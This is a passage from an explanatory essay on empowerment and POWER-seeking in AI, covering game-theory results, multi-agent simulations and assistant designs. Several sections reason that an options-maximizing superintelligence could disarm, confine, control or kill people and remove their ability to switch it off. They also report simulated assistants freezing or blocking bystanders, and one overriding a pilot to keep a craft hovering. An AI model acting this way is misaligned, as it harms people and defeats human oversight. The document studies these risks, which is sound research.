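where $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ is an action, $\sigma$ is the list of everyone's strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the same list without player $i$. The function $f_i$ gives the reward that the player can expect. POWER is thus what a player could get from the best possible reply to what everyone else is doing, averaged over the player's possible goals. Jacob Stavrianos, who posts as midco, and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game

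$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \geq c$$

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof is short. What the players actually receive adds up to $c$, and a player's best reply earns at least as much as whatever the player is doing now. The total can therefore exceed $c$ only if somebody is making a mistake.

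In a simple game, two players each show a coin. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time and has a POWER of 1. The other player also has a POWER of 1, because switching to tails would win every time. Their POWER totals 2, although there is only one point to win. If both toss their coins, neither can do better than win half the time, and the total falls to 1. As players with opposed goals become more skilled, their total POWER falls, until one can gain POWER only if the other loses it.

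If the rules change so that both players win a point when the coins match, the players gain POWER together by coordinating. When both show heads, each again has a POWER of 1, and neither has any reason to take POWER from the other. When both toss their coins, each has a POWER of only 0.5. midco and TurnTrout suspect, but did not prove, that when all players have the same rewards, each can have as much POWER as in that player's best case.

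One commenter on the post found the theorem rather obvious, since playing a constant-sum game well leaves less for everyone else. Another objected that, by this measure, the players collectively have more power the worse they all play. Turner replied that intuitions about power are wrong here, and that bad play does create openings. That defence is fair as long as nobody reads POWER as a measure of how well people are doing, since two beginners playing chess both have the POWER to win even though only one of them will.

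A third commenter asked whether POWER is also scarce in games that are not constant-sum. Stavrianos answered that this was only a conjecture. The commenter then pointed out that in real life new ideas create moves that nobody had before, as the human's inventions do in the five-switch example. The maze, with its independent goals and correlations between −0.3 and −0.6, lies between the two coin games.

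### A human who can learn

In the coin games, a player has POWER if a better reply is available, whether or not the player finds it, but the POWER of the human in the maze includes only what its fixed habits achieve. A real person who was shut in a dead end once would probably avoid it afterwards. That person would have more POWER than the simulated human, but still less than without the AI, because a corridor too dangerous to enter is also a lost option.

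Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI developers make the same simplification when they train systems in a world that does not respond to them. Once a system is in use, people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other AIs adapt. The harder a system exploits a regularity, the more reason others have to change it, so the exploitation tends to undermine itself. If that is right, an AI could not rely on humans walking into the same trap for long.

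However, Trivedi and colleagues also observe that developers can update an AI within days, while people take weeks to years to develop new skills, laws and customs. That difference in speed is the reason for freezing the human. Adaptation protects people only if it happens before they are trapped, and a person already in the corridor has nowhere to go, however quickly they learn. Harris agreed with a commenter that the frozen human is a useful model for the long run, when AI is vastly faster than people, but not for the transition.

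In preliminary, unpublished tests, the optimized AI exploited the human more easily when the human had first learned beside an AI with fixed habits instead of one that moved at random. This result is plausible, because someone who has only dealt with predictable machines would be badly prepared for one that changes its behaviour to take advantage of them.

### Useful on average

Each AI in the maze pursues a single randomly drawn goal, not POWER, which is only an average over many such goals. Thorstad objects to reading too much into these averages. He argues that an agent pursues its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so what most possible goals would favour is weak evidence of what a given agent will do. An AI in the maze whose goal had nothing to do with the corridor might walk past it every time.

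Turner has added a different warning at the top of a later copy of Stavrianos's post. He now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards shape a system's internals during training but don't necessarily become its goals. This does not affect the maze calculations, which assume that each agent follows the best policy for its reward, but it makes it harder to use them to predict how an AI trained with rewards would behave.

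Neither objection helps much if the machine's final goal is POWER itself. It would then seek the states where the human is in the corridor and the machine is two steps from the exit. Being able to trap the human would not be enough, because the human has other plans and would sooner or later walk out, which would lower the machine's POWER. To keep its advantage, the machine would have to block the exit or find some other way to keep the human inside.

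## Tied pendulums, flocks and what an agent counts as its state

The AI in the maze pursued a randomly drawn goal against a human who could not adapt. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that all act at once, each with the sole goal of maximizing its own options, or empowerment. The study is about robots and animal groups, not superintelligence, but in its simulations one agent can be much stronger than another, whereas Wissner-Gross's cooperation puzzle used two evenly matched discs.

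### Other agents as noise

Each agent senses one number about its own future, such as the angle it will be at. At every step, the simulation goes through the same calculation:

1. It works out what would happen up to the horizon if nobody did anything, and how far a small push by each agent would shift each agent's later reading.
2. For each agent, it treats the effect of the agent's own pushes as a signal. The effect of everybody else's pushes counts as noise, on top of the error in the agent's sensor.
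3. Each agent in turn picks the spread of possible pushes, within a fixed power budget, that gets the most information through the noise. The agents repeat this until none of them wants to change, which is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Each agent then makes the real move that gives it the most empowerment at the next step, on the assumption that the others do nothing in the meantime.

For an agent that senses a single number, empowerment in bits comes out as

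$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N+Q}\right)$$

where $P$ is how widely the agent's own pushes can spread its later reading, $Q$ is how widely the other agents' pushes can spread it, and $N$ is the sensor error, all three measured as variances. With $P = 15$ and $N = 1$, an agent on its own has 2 bits. A neighbour that adds noise of $Q = 4$ cuts this to 1 bit.

With only one number to control, an agent's best spread of pushes is the same whatever the others do, and it always uses the whole power budget. The agents therefore have nothing to bargain over in reaching the equilibrium, and $Q$ depends on what the neighbours *could* do from where they are. A strong neighbour that never pushes counts for as much noise as an equally strong one in the same position that pushes constantly.

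### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the first experiment, two pendulums hang side by side with an elastic tendon joining their tips. The agent controlling each pendulum can twist only that pendulum's hinge and sense only its angle. The horizon is 1.3 seconds. Shah and colleagues varied each agent's maximum torque separately.

An agent that maximizes empowerment tends to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. According to *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017), an agent can steer a weakly powered pendulum to more states from the top than from the bottom. Gravity amplifies a small push at the top but undoes one at the bottom. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, a slight push at the top shifts the angle 1.3 seconds later about 37 times as far as the same push at the bottom. In an earlier simulation of a single pendulum, Tiomkin and colleagues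 found that an empowerment-maximizer swung it back and forth at full torque for about 13 seconds before it reached the top, then kept it there with tiny torques.

When one of the tied agents is much stronger, it usually rises and stays up, and through the tendon it keeps the weaker one from rising. When the two have similar strength, they can rise together. Both then have high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent has with a weak partner. With a maximum torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent ever got up on its own.

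The torques largely settle whether the strong agent dominates or cooperates, so the agent doesn't choose between them. It has no interest in the weaker agent's angle because it doesn't sense it, and the weaker agent stays down as a side effect. But the formula gives the strong agent a reason to want a weak neighbour, and this reason doesn't disappear as the gap in strength grows. Suppose that $P$ is a million, $N$ is 1 and the neighbour's $Q$ is a thousand, so the neighbour's influence is a thousand times smaller than the agent's. The agent has 4.98 bits, but would have 9.97 if the neighbour could do nothing. Moving to a more sensitive position wouldn't solve the problem, because a position that amplifies the agent's pushes tends to amplify the neighbour's too.

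Such a superintelligence would not necessarily consider humans too weak to matter. If it controlled its surroundings very precisely, even small human disturbances could greatly reduce its empowerment. In the simulation, an agent can't reduce its neighbour's torque, but a superintelligence might well be able to disarm people.

A stronger agent can help a weaker one. When Shah and colleagues gave one agent the goal of maximizing its partner's empowerment, the partner swung upright in many cases where it never could have alone, and helpers with more torque could lift weaker partners. When the gap in ability is large, the outcome depends more on whose options the stronger agent counts.

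### A flock that splits in two

In the second experiment, 125 agents move across a plane at constant speed. A built-in rule, taken from a standard model of flocking by Tamás Vicsek and others, turns each agent toward the average direction of its neighbours. Each agent can also steer and senses only its own heading.

Without steering, the agents soon all move the same way, and their average empowerment falls steadily as they line up. When each one steers to maximize its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the agents never all line up. Starting from random headings, they first form thin strands and then settle into two streams moving in opposite directions.

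This may be because an agent that heads the same way as its neighbours is like a pendulum at the bottom, since the flocking rule pulls it back whenever it turns. An agent heading the opposite way is like a pendulum at the top, where a slight turn grows. This explanation fits a further run with 100 agents, in which 99 tried to maximize the empowerment of the other one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others lined up with one another and the leader moved against them.

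The followers gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could have more. Shah and colleagues gave them that goal, and the leader did not impose it. But a selfish leader would gain from such an arrangement if it could bring it about, and persuasion and force might work equally well.

### Free, still, obedient or gone

A machine that maximizes empowerment has a reason to quiet its neighbours, but it could do that by controlling or killing them. The next table applies the formula above to invented numbers, with the sensor error set to 1.

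| The neighbour | $P$ | $Q$ | Machine's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 15 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Cannot act | 15 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Is dead | 15 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Carries out the machine's orders | 63 | 0 | 3 bits |

A person who can't act disturbs the machine no more than a dead person does. The machine might prefer captivity because it can release people later, or killing because captives need guards and sometimes escape. Obedient people are more useful to it than captive or dead ones, because they extend what it can do. It therefore has a reason to control people rather than kill them, unless robots could do the same work with the same resources.

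The flock offers some support for this. An agent alone on the plane could turn only by its own steering, while a leader among opposed followers probably gets extra turning from the flocking rule. A compliant crowd may therefore be worth more to it than empty space. The study did not test this directly by running the agent without neighbours.

In Shah and colleagues' version of the calculation, the machine would gain by taking away people's ability to switch it off, even if they promised to obey, because it counts what people could do. A machine with a good model of people might leave powerful tools with those it was sure it understood, since behaviour it can predict is not noise, but those people would have to stay predictable.

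### A flock that stays together

In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) also simulated a flock of agents that keep their options open, but got the opposite result. Each agent is a disc with a ring of 40 visual sensors, and a sensor switches on when other discs fill more than half of its slice of the view. At each step, the disc can fly straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It considers every sequence of four moves and makes the first move that leads to the largest number of different sensor patterns along the way.

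Fifty such discs stay together and fly in almost the same direction, though no rule tells them to gather or line up. Their order is about 0.98, where 1 means that all headings are identical. This is within 1 percent of a typical value for flocks of starlings. The discs also rarely collide, because a disc doesn't count any futures after a crash. Staying close to others gives a disc more varied views, since its neighbours shift across its view whenever it moves, while a disc on its own would see the same blank ring everywhere.

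These discs value one another only as part of their surroundings. Each disc assumes that the others will fly straight on at a steady speed, so drones that actually did so would serve it just as well. In a follow-up, *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, the physicist Matthew Turner (2023; not the Turner of the POWER theorems) let each disc allow for random turns in its neighbours' future paths. Order was highest when discs expected turns of roughly 5 to 7 degrees per step, close to how much their neighbours actually turned. It broke down only when discs expected turns of about 45 degrees, whereas random turns in their actual flight destroyed it at about 12 degrees.

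A third flock, the one that Hornischer and colleagues simulated, behaves differently again.

| Simulation | What an agent counts | What others are to it | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Its own headings that it can bring about | Noise | Splits into two opposing streams |
| Charlesworth and Turner | Different views it could see | Moving scenery | Flies together in one direction |
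| Hornischer and colleagues | Room for its own random walks | Obstacles | Stays scattered if the walks are short, forms chains or cells if they are longer |

Shah and colleagues say the choice of sensor is one reason their flock differs from Charlesworth and Turner's, but it can't be the only one. Their agents have a built-in tendency to align with their neighbours' heading, which the visual discs lack. They also model their neighbours' movement as unpredictable, while the discs' model has neighbours flying straight. Nobody has yet compared the two sensors in the same flock. The pushable box on a grid gives clearer evidence of the sensor's effect, because the agent's preferred places changed when only the sensor was changed.

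Salge and colleagues describe another case, from work by Philippe Capdepuy, in which agents on a grid sense how many others lie in each direction. An agent's readings hardly vary when it is far from the others, and it can't move when it is in a crowd. Populations that evolved to maximize empowerment settled between these extremes and built up structures, because structure gave them something to sense.

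A superintelligence could likewise treat people differently depending on its sensor. If it sensed only its own machinery, people would matter to it mainly as interference. If it sensed a wide scene with people in it, it might want them nearby and moving. If it sensed people's behaviour as something to influence, it would have a direct reason to control them. Shah and colleagues mention that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but their agents seek control only over their own states.

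### Down to the molecules

A machine that maximizes options also needs a level of detail at which to count its states. At a fine enough level, disorder can look like many options. Boiling one gram of water that is already at 100 degrees Celsius increases its entropy by about $6 \times 10^{23}$ bits, because the molecules of steam can be in so many more arrangements. Writing out the genomes of all eight billion people would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ bits. A machine that counted every molecular arrangement as a separate state, whether or not it could choose between them, would find more than ten thousand times as much variety in the steam as in the genomes, and would have little reason to keep people intact rather than vaporize them.

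Wissner-Gross and Freer avoid this in their simulations by describing each disc only by its position and momentum and applying random jolts only to the parts that the causal entropic force acts on. But their principle doesn't require that description. Kappen's *Comment* adds that in continuous time, path entropy depends on a reference that the original paper doesn't specify.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that disorder can attract agents in a simulation. They made one room of a simulated house noisy, so that an agent there jumped to a random neighbouring spot whatever it tried to do. Agents that gave weight to the variety of states as well as the variety of their own actions could be drawn to the room, and more weight on states made the attraction stronger. Whether they went in also depended on their discount factor, because an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to avoid a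 place where it can't reliably get to food.

Empowerment avoids the steam problem because the machine can't choose where each molecule goes. But it can still go wrong depending on how coarsely the agent's state is measured. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a line that can move 0.2 in either direction, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can reach two different readings, but at 1.0 only one, so it prefers 1.5 even though the line is the same everywhere. A machine that sorted human lives into crude categories might likewise push people toward the border between two categories, just because a small change there would move them from one to the other.

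Too much detail removes the preferences. If an agent could sense every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different reading, and every place would score the same. Charlesworth and Turner's flock has a similar limit, because every view is unique when there are too many visual sensors. Turner puts the workable range at roughly 10 to 100 sensors.

A neighbour also takes away more of an agent's options when the agent's sensors are more accurate. In the example with $P$ at a million and $Q$ at a thousand, the strong agent lost almost five bits to the neighbour because the sensor error was only 1. If the error were a thousand, it would lose only half a bit, because the neighbour's disturbances would be hard to distinguish from sensor error. A machine that measured the world coarsely could therefore leave humans free and lose few options. A superintelligence would probably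 have good sensors, and would gain options by building better ones.

### Keeping apart

In Shah and colleagues' flock, agents far apart had almost no influence on each other, which is more encouraging for humans. Averaged over three random arrangements of the flock, pairs less than 1.76 units apart influenced each other about 700 times as strongly as pairs 1.76 to 3.52 units apart. The closest pairs influenced each other nearly eight trillion times as strongly as the most distant pairs, which were more than 5.28 units apart. At that distance, $Q$ is practically zero, so an agent gains nothing by quieting its neighbour.

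If people and a superintelligence stayed far enough apart, then, the superintelligence might have no reason to control them. It might not need much room, either. Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent seeking empowerment could stay in a relatively small area if it had many states to switch between.

But agents in the flock are safe at a distance from one another partly because they look only a short way ahead. Influence passes from neighbour to neighbour, and over a whole run it organized even agents that were never in direct contact into the two streams. Agents that looked further ahead would take more of these indirect effects into account. Similarly, when Charlesworth and Turner's discs start out widely scattered, they break up into separate groups, but less readily if they look further ahead. A far-sighted superintelligence would have to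 consider what people on another planet might build in a century, including a rival.

The simulated agents also need nothing from the places where others fly. They burn no fuel and take up no land, so they lose nothing by staying away. A machine that wanted Earth's materials would have a reason to come closer even if the people there did not disturb it.

A superintelligence could also separate itself from people by moving them instead of leaving. People already live close to the power stations, factories and cables that it would probably depend on at first. It could move to the asteroids to get its equipment away from them, but confining them to a remote reserve would keep them just as far away.

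## An assistant that widens one person's options at a bystander's cost

A machine gains by moving people to a remote reserve only if it is designed to increase its own options. Several research groups have designed assistants to increase a human's options instead, much as Shah and colleagues' helper pendulums did for their partners. This resembles the precaution Wissner-Gross recommended, except that nearly all of these assistants serve one person rather than humanity, which leaves everyone else a bystander.

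### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help, and it may guess wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed rewarding the assistant for raising the person's empowerment, which should make any goal easier to reach. They imagine a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, but clearing a path for them to walk would also leave them in control of where they go.

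In the first simulation by Du and colleagues, a person on a grid heads for a goal but cannot move the blocks in the way, while the assistant can. In one test, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two always succeeded if the real goal was on the list, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. If the real goal was missing from the list, the person reached it in only 55 percent of trials. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues also tested an approximation that needs less computation, with real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

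Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the idea to larger worlds by maximizing what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state at that step, and $s^+$ is a later state. This version measures the influence of people's actual behaviour, whereas ordinary empowerment measures the most influence they could have. Someone who always does the same thing in a given situation therefore scores zero there, however many options they have.

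In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people. They proved that high effective empowerment, if measured far enough ahead, guarantees the person a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly, which human goals do not.

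### Coding assistants that know when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to complete only text it can predict with some confidence and to leave the rest to the programmer. Typing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should type it and stop where a real choice begins. In the version that people tried, the training examples stopped before the probability of the whole completion fell below one in sixteen.

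The researchers first tested the method on hard programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average nearly three times as high as with a conventionally trained assistant. Then 18 people tried both the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78 percent said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's. But it made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 on average instead of 21. People may therefore have liked it partly because it interrupted them less. The researchers suggest, in the summary of the published version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and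 leaves them the interesting work.

This is good evidence that the method can produce a pleasant coding assistant, but weaker evidence that it would keep people in charge, because the assistant leaves people only the decisions it cannot predict. The researchers suggest that assistants in other software could carry out predictable actions automatically. A superintelligence that followed the same rule and could foresee nearly everything a person would do would leave that person very few decisions. The researchers also warn that an assistant trained to empower *itself* would be a general power-seeking agent.

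### Options that nobody wants

An assistant can raise someone's empowerment without helping them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can do one of two things:

- It can switch on a board of seven toggles that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one toggle or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
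- It can let the person reach the goals. The person can reach any of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the toggles, and the person would never reach any goal. This is the same kind of mistake as exchanging a city's water switch for a hall light switch, except that here the assistant makes it while serving the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random environments with no useless toggles. Even there, a person's empowerment had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with a score based on their chances of attaining their goals.

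Measuring how well an observer could tell what the person wanted does not solve the problem. Suppose someone with two possible goals gets what they want 90 percent of the time. If the assistant then swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other or nothing, the observer learns exactly as much as before, but the person never gets what they want.

People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues note that a family with a child has far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, and that nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason.

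### Three agents on a small grid

A series of simulations called Disempower-Grid tests what happens to people whom the assistant does not serve. Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The researchers compare the learned assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random. The learned assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A), \qquad J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t E_B(S_t)\right]$$

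$E_B(S_t)$ is the bystander's empowerment in the state at time $t$, so $J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less. $\pi_A$ is the learned assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the random assistant's. The definition compares the two policies, so if the random assistant would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, a learned assistant that never does so counts as disempowering.

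The researchers prove that the bystander ends up disempowered if the learned assistant makes moves that help the user and harm the bystander more often than the random one does, and its other behaviour doesn't make up for the harm. Suppose that the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits in total from each harmful move, and that the assistant makes the equivalent of ten more of them than the random assistant would. The bystander then loses at least 3 bits, and only an equally large benefit from the assistant's other behaviour could cancel the loss. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it draws attention to how often an assistant uses its opportunities to harm bystanders, not just to whether those opportunities exist.

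To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 400 random layouts of 5 by 5 cells with walls and movable boxes. They placed boxes beside the user's starting cell so that the assistant would have something to do. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal cell, earn one point on arrival, and get a new goal somewhere else. The researchers trained two kinds of assistant by trial and error. The empowerment-maximizing assistant learns to keep the user's empowerment high without knowing the user's goal, while the goal-inference assistant learns to act on the goal the user seems to have. Neither is rewarded or penalized for what happens to the bystander.

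The measure of empowerment estimates how much knowing an agent's first move helps predict which cell the agent will be in after three steps, if every other move is random. Three steps are enough for an agent in the centre of an empty grid of this size to reach 21 of the 25 cells.

The layouts fall into four sets of 100, and the assistant's abilities differ from set to set. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

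| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. The choice of objective therefore mattered most for the more capable assistants. This is the most relevant finding for a superintelligence, but it comes from only four sets of abilities.

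### Why the strongest assistant was both best and worst

The assistant that could freeze people harmed bystanders least often when it maximized the user's empowerment and most often when it pursued the user's goal. The researchers think the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, which freezing effectively stops. By contrast, the calculation of the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the researchers suggest that an assistant maximizing empowerment already allows for these movements and has no reason to suppress them.

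This explanation is plausible for the simulation, but it may not hold for a more careful machine. By Shah and colleagues' formula, a neighbour who can act lowers an agent's empowerment, so an assistant maximizing the user's empowerment should still gain something by freezing the bystander, even if it already allows for the disturbance the bystander causes. It would gain nothing only if its calculation treated a frozen bystander as still moving. In that case the low rate would come from a shortcut that a superintelligence with a better model of the world would not take.

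The last row is also harder to interpret because it compares the learned assistant with a random one. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which makes it easier for the learned assistant to look harmless. The fall from 31 to 27 percent is also too small to show that the ability to freeze people made the empowerment-maximizing assistant any safer.

The larger drop, from 56 to 31 percent, came when that assistant could move a box without being next to it. The researchers suggest that it then had more ways to help the user, so it harmed the bystander by accident less often. It also no longer had a body that could get in the way. Goal inference showed no comparable improvement, with rates of 61 and 58 percent.

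### How bystanders lost their options

In one of the layouts where bystanders lost the most, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened only when the assistant was maximizing empowerment. An assistant working toward the user's goal would have had less reason to end up there.

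In another layout, the assistant moved boxes in from the sides of the grid until only a narrow gap remained, then stood in it. It had no information about where the bystander wanted to go, and it stayed there until the user came that way. The bottleneck appeared in only some training runs, so chance in the training seems to matter.

A third bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere on the grid, but it learned to leave the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander lost more under goal inference because an assistant that maximizes empowerment has some reason to open the corner. The user might go there, even if the user has no plans to.

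The most direct harm was freezing. Whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby, the assistant froze the bystander again.

None of these assistants had a goal that involved gaining power for itself or harming anyone. The researchers add that the assistants made harmful moves even when they could have made reversible or mutually beneficial ones. As in Harris and Suo's maze, people could lose options but could not die.

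### Adding the bystander's options to the count

One remedy is to make the assistant maximize the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. The researchers tried this on 110 further layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal. An assistant that counted only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less.

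So the remedy helped about half the time, but it made the assistant less useful to the user. In one layout that the researchers describe in detail, both people still did better than they would have with a random assistant, so the user kept part of the benefit of having an assistant. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, which the researchers leave open.

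As with the five switches, a plain sum doesn't protect any particular person. The two people counted equally in this test, but the researchers see no correct way to set the weights. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which is hard with one stranger and much harder with a crowd.

### What the grids leave out

Bystanders on these grids cannot trade, invent, complain or retaliate, and they do not learn to avoid an assistant that keeps blocking them. Real people do all of these things, and the five-switch example shows that even one useful skill can reverse a machine's choice. The rates therefore apply to bystanders who are in the way and contribute nothing. The researchers propose future work on bystanders who adapt, since adaptation might or might not end the harm.

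The three-step horizon leaves out anything a free bystander might build later, for the user or as a rival to the machine. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost options, not how much they lost.

Goal inference might work better with real people than with the simulated users, who want only to reach a cell and so give the assistant no reason to leave the bystander alone. Most people would be appalled if their assistant froze a bystander, and an assistant that understood their wishes would take that into account. But a superintelligence that understood its user's wishes equally well would not protect bystanders in this way if the user wanted to rule over them.

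### A superintelligence with one client

A machine that counts only one person's options could treat everyone else much as it would if it counted only its own. In the room with five switches, imagine that the machine sets its three exactly as a client asks, while the client controls the fourth and a bystander controls the fifth. The client has 4 bits, and would have 5 if the machine seized the bystander's switch for the client. The bystander would lose that switch whether the machine took it for itself or for the client.

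The client is better off than people would be under a machine that maximized its own options. This machine adds more to the client's empowerment by following the client's orders than by ignoring them, so it has a reason to obey. If its measure of the client's options included what other people do, it would have the same reason to make bystanders obey the client.

A kind client might not be able to prevent this. Empowerment counts unused options, so the machine would have a reason to take the bystander's switch even if the client never wanted it. If the client ordered the machine to give the switch back, it could comply without reducing the client's options, as long as the client could reclaim the switch later. But a permanent gift would reduce those options, so the machine would have the same reason to resist it as an assistant would have to discourage a family from having a child.

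If the machine served a company or a country instead of one person, everyone outside that group would be a bystander. Myers and colleagues urge developers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximize, given how unfairly people have shared power in the past. They also point out that changing one sign in the formula would make an assistant *minimize* someone's empowerment, and that people might use this to handicap political opponents. Even without that change, a superintelligence serving one side could handicap its opponents if their freedom limited what its own side could do.

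## Machines built to count every human's options

A designer who wanted to leave nobody out could write every person's options into the machine's goal. Proposals of this kind began with one robot working beside one person. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, looked for a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself. Robots cannot reliably tell what counts as "harm", so the two researchers proposed three quantities that a robot could calculate instead:

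- The person's empowerment is how much the person's actions can change what the person later senses. A robot that raises it has a reason to protect the person and stay out of the way.
- Transfer empowerment is how much the person's actions can change what the *robot* later senses. It is high when the robot responds to the person consistently, and it takes the place of obedience.
- The robot's own empowerment falls to zero if the robot breaks down, so raising it amounts to self-preservation.

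In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way but does not hurt the robot. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment blocks the beam with its body, but only when the person is close enough to use the gap. Maximizing its own empowerment keeps the robot away from people, because it shuts down for safety whenever someone comes too near. Transfer empowerment, which measures the person's influence over the robot, is highest in a ring around the person. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop in the same place, because the robot loses control over where it goes when the person can decide that instead.

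Maximizing the sum of the three quantities, weighted equally, would protect the human in the room with five switches. If the machine leaves the human alone, the machine has 3 bits, the human has 2, and the human's switches can change 2 bits of what the machine senses, for a total of 7. A takeover leaves only the machine's 5 bits. Without the 2 bits of transfer empowerment, both outcomes would total 5. But if the takeover also let the machine build five more switches, its total would rise to 10, and a superintelligence could probably build many more than five.

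Salge and Polani do not set the weights. They suspect that a robot that plans far enough ahead would need to maximize only the person's empowerment, since it would keep itself working and responsive so that it could continue to help. They imagine a robot that can prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth by giving one person a scratch. A far-sighted robot would inflict the scratch, because people without robots would be less safe later. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but the same calculation could justify far worse injuries if the robot expected enough benefit from them.

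### Other people's power as almost the whole goal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) applies the idea to superintelligence. Power helps with nearly any aim, so an AI could help people by giving them more of it, without first learning what they value. Cannell expects advanced AIs to need an estimate of their own power and a model of other minds anyway, so an altruistic AI would differ from a selfish one mainly in whose power it maximized.

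That makes the altruistic AI easier to build but hard to recognize. Cannell accepts that it would first gather power for itself so it could help more later, and that nobody could tell it from a selfish AI by its words or actions alone.

The argument depends on Cannell's claim that, for a wide range of values, the best plan for increasing someone's power becomes the best plan for serving their values as planning grows more far-sighted (as the discount factor approaches 1). This is plausible only for the early steps of a plan, because an agent with a particular goal, like the paperclip machine, eventually uses up the power it has gathered.

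Cannell cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep as many places as possible within another agent's reach. The assistant opened a door and stepped aside, which let the other agent collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel can reach few places.

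### People who want fewer options

Parents put a fence at the top of a staircase even though it takes away a toddler's option of jumping down. A defender of empowerment can reply that the fence protects more options than it removes, since a fall can cripple or kill. On this view, the machine should judge the danger by its own better understanding rather than the child's. That is sensible for toddlers, but a superintelligence might understand most dangers better than any adult does, and could restrict adults' choices for the same reason.

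Spending money on a good meal is harder to justify as a way to gain options. Commenters on Cannell's post objected that the AI would want people to accumulate resources and never use them. One pointed out that when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in their landing game, the assistant overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a landed craft can reach fewer places. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that a far-sighted assistant would land if fuel were limited and the pilot had a life to lead afterward.

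To handle the example of the meal, Cannell would have the AI learn what people want in the short term and pursue empowerment only in the long term, which is why the title includes "almost". But people permanently give up some of their most important options, for example when they marry or take a vow. An AI that followed people's wishes only in the short term would have a reason to talk them out of marrying or taking the vow.

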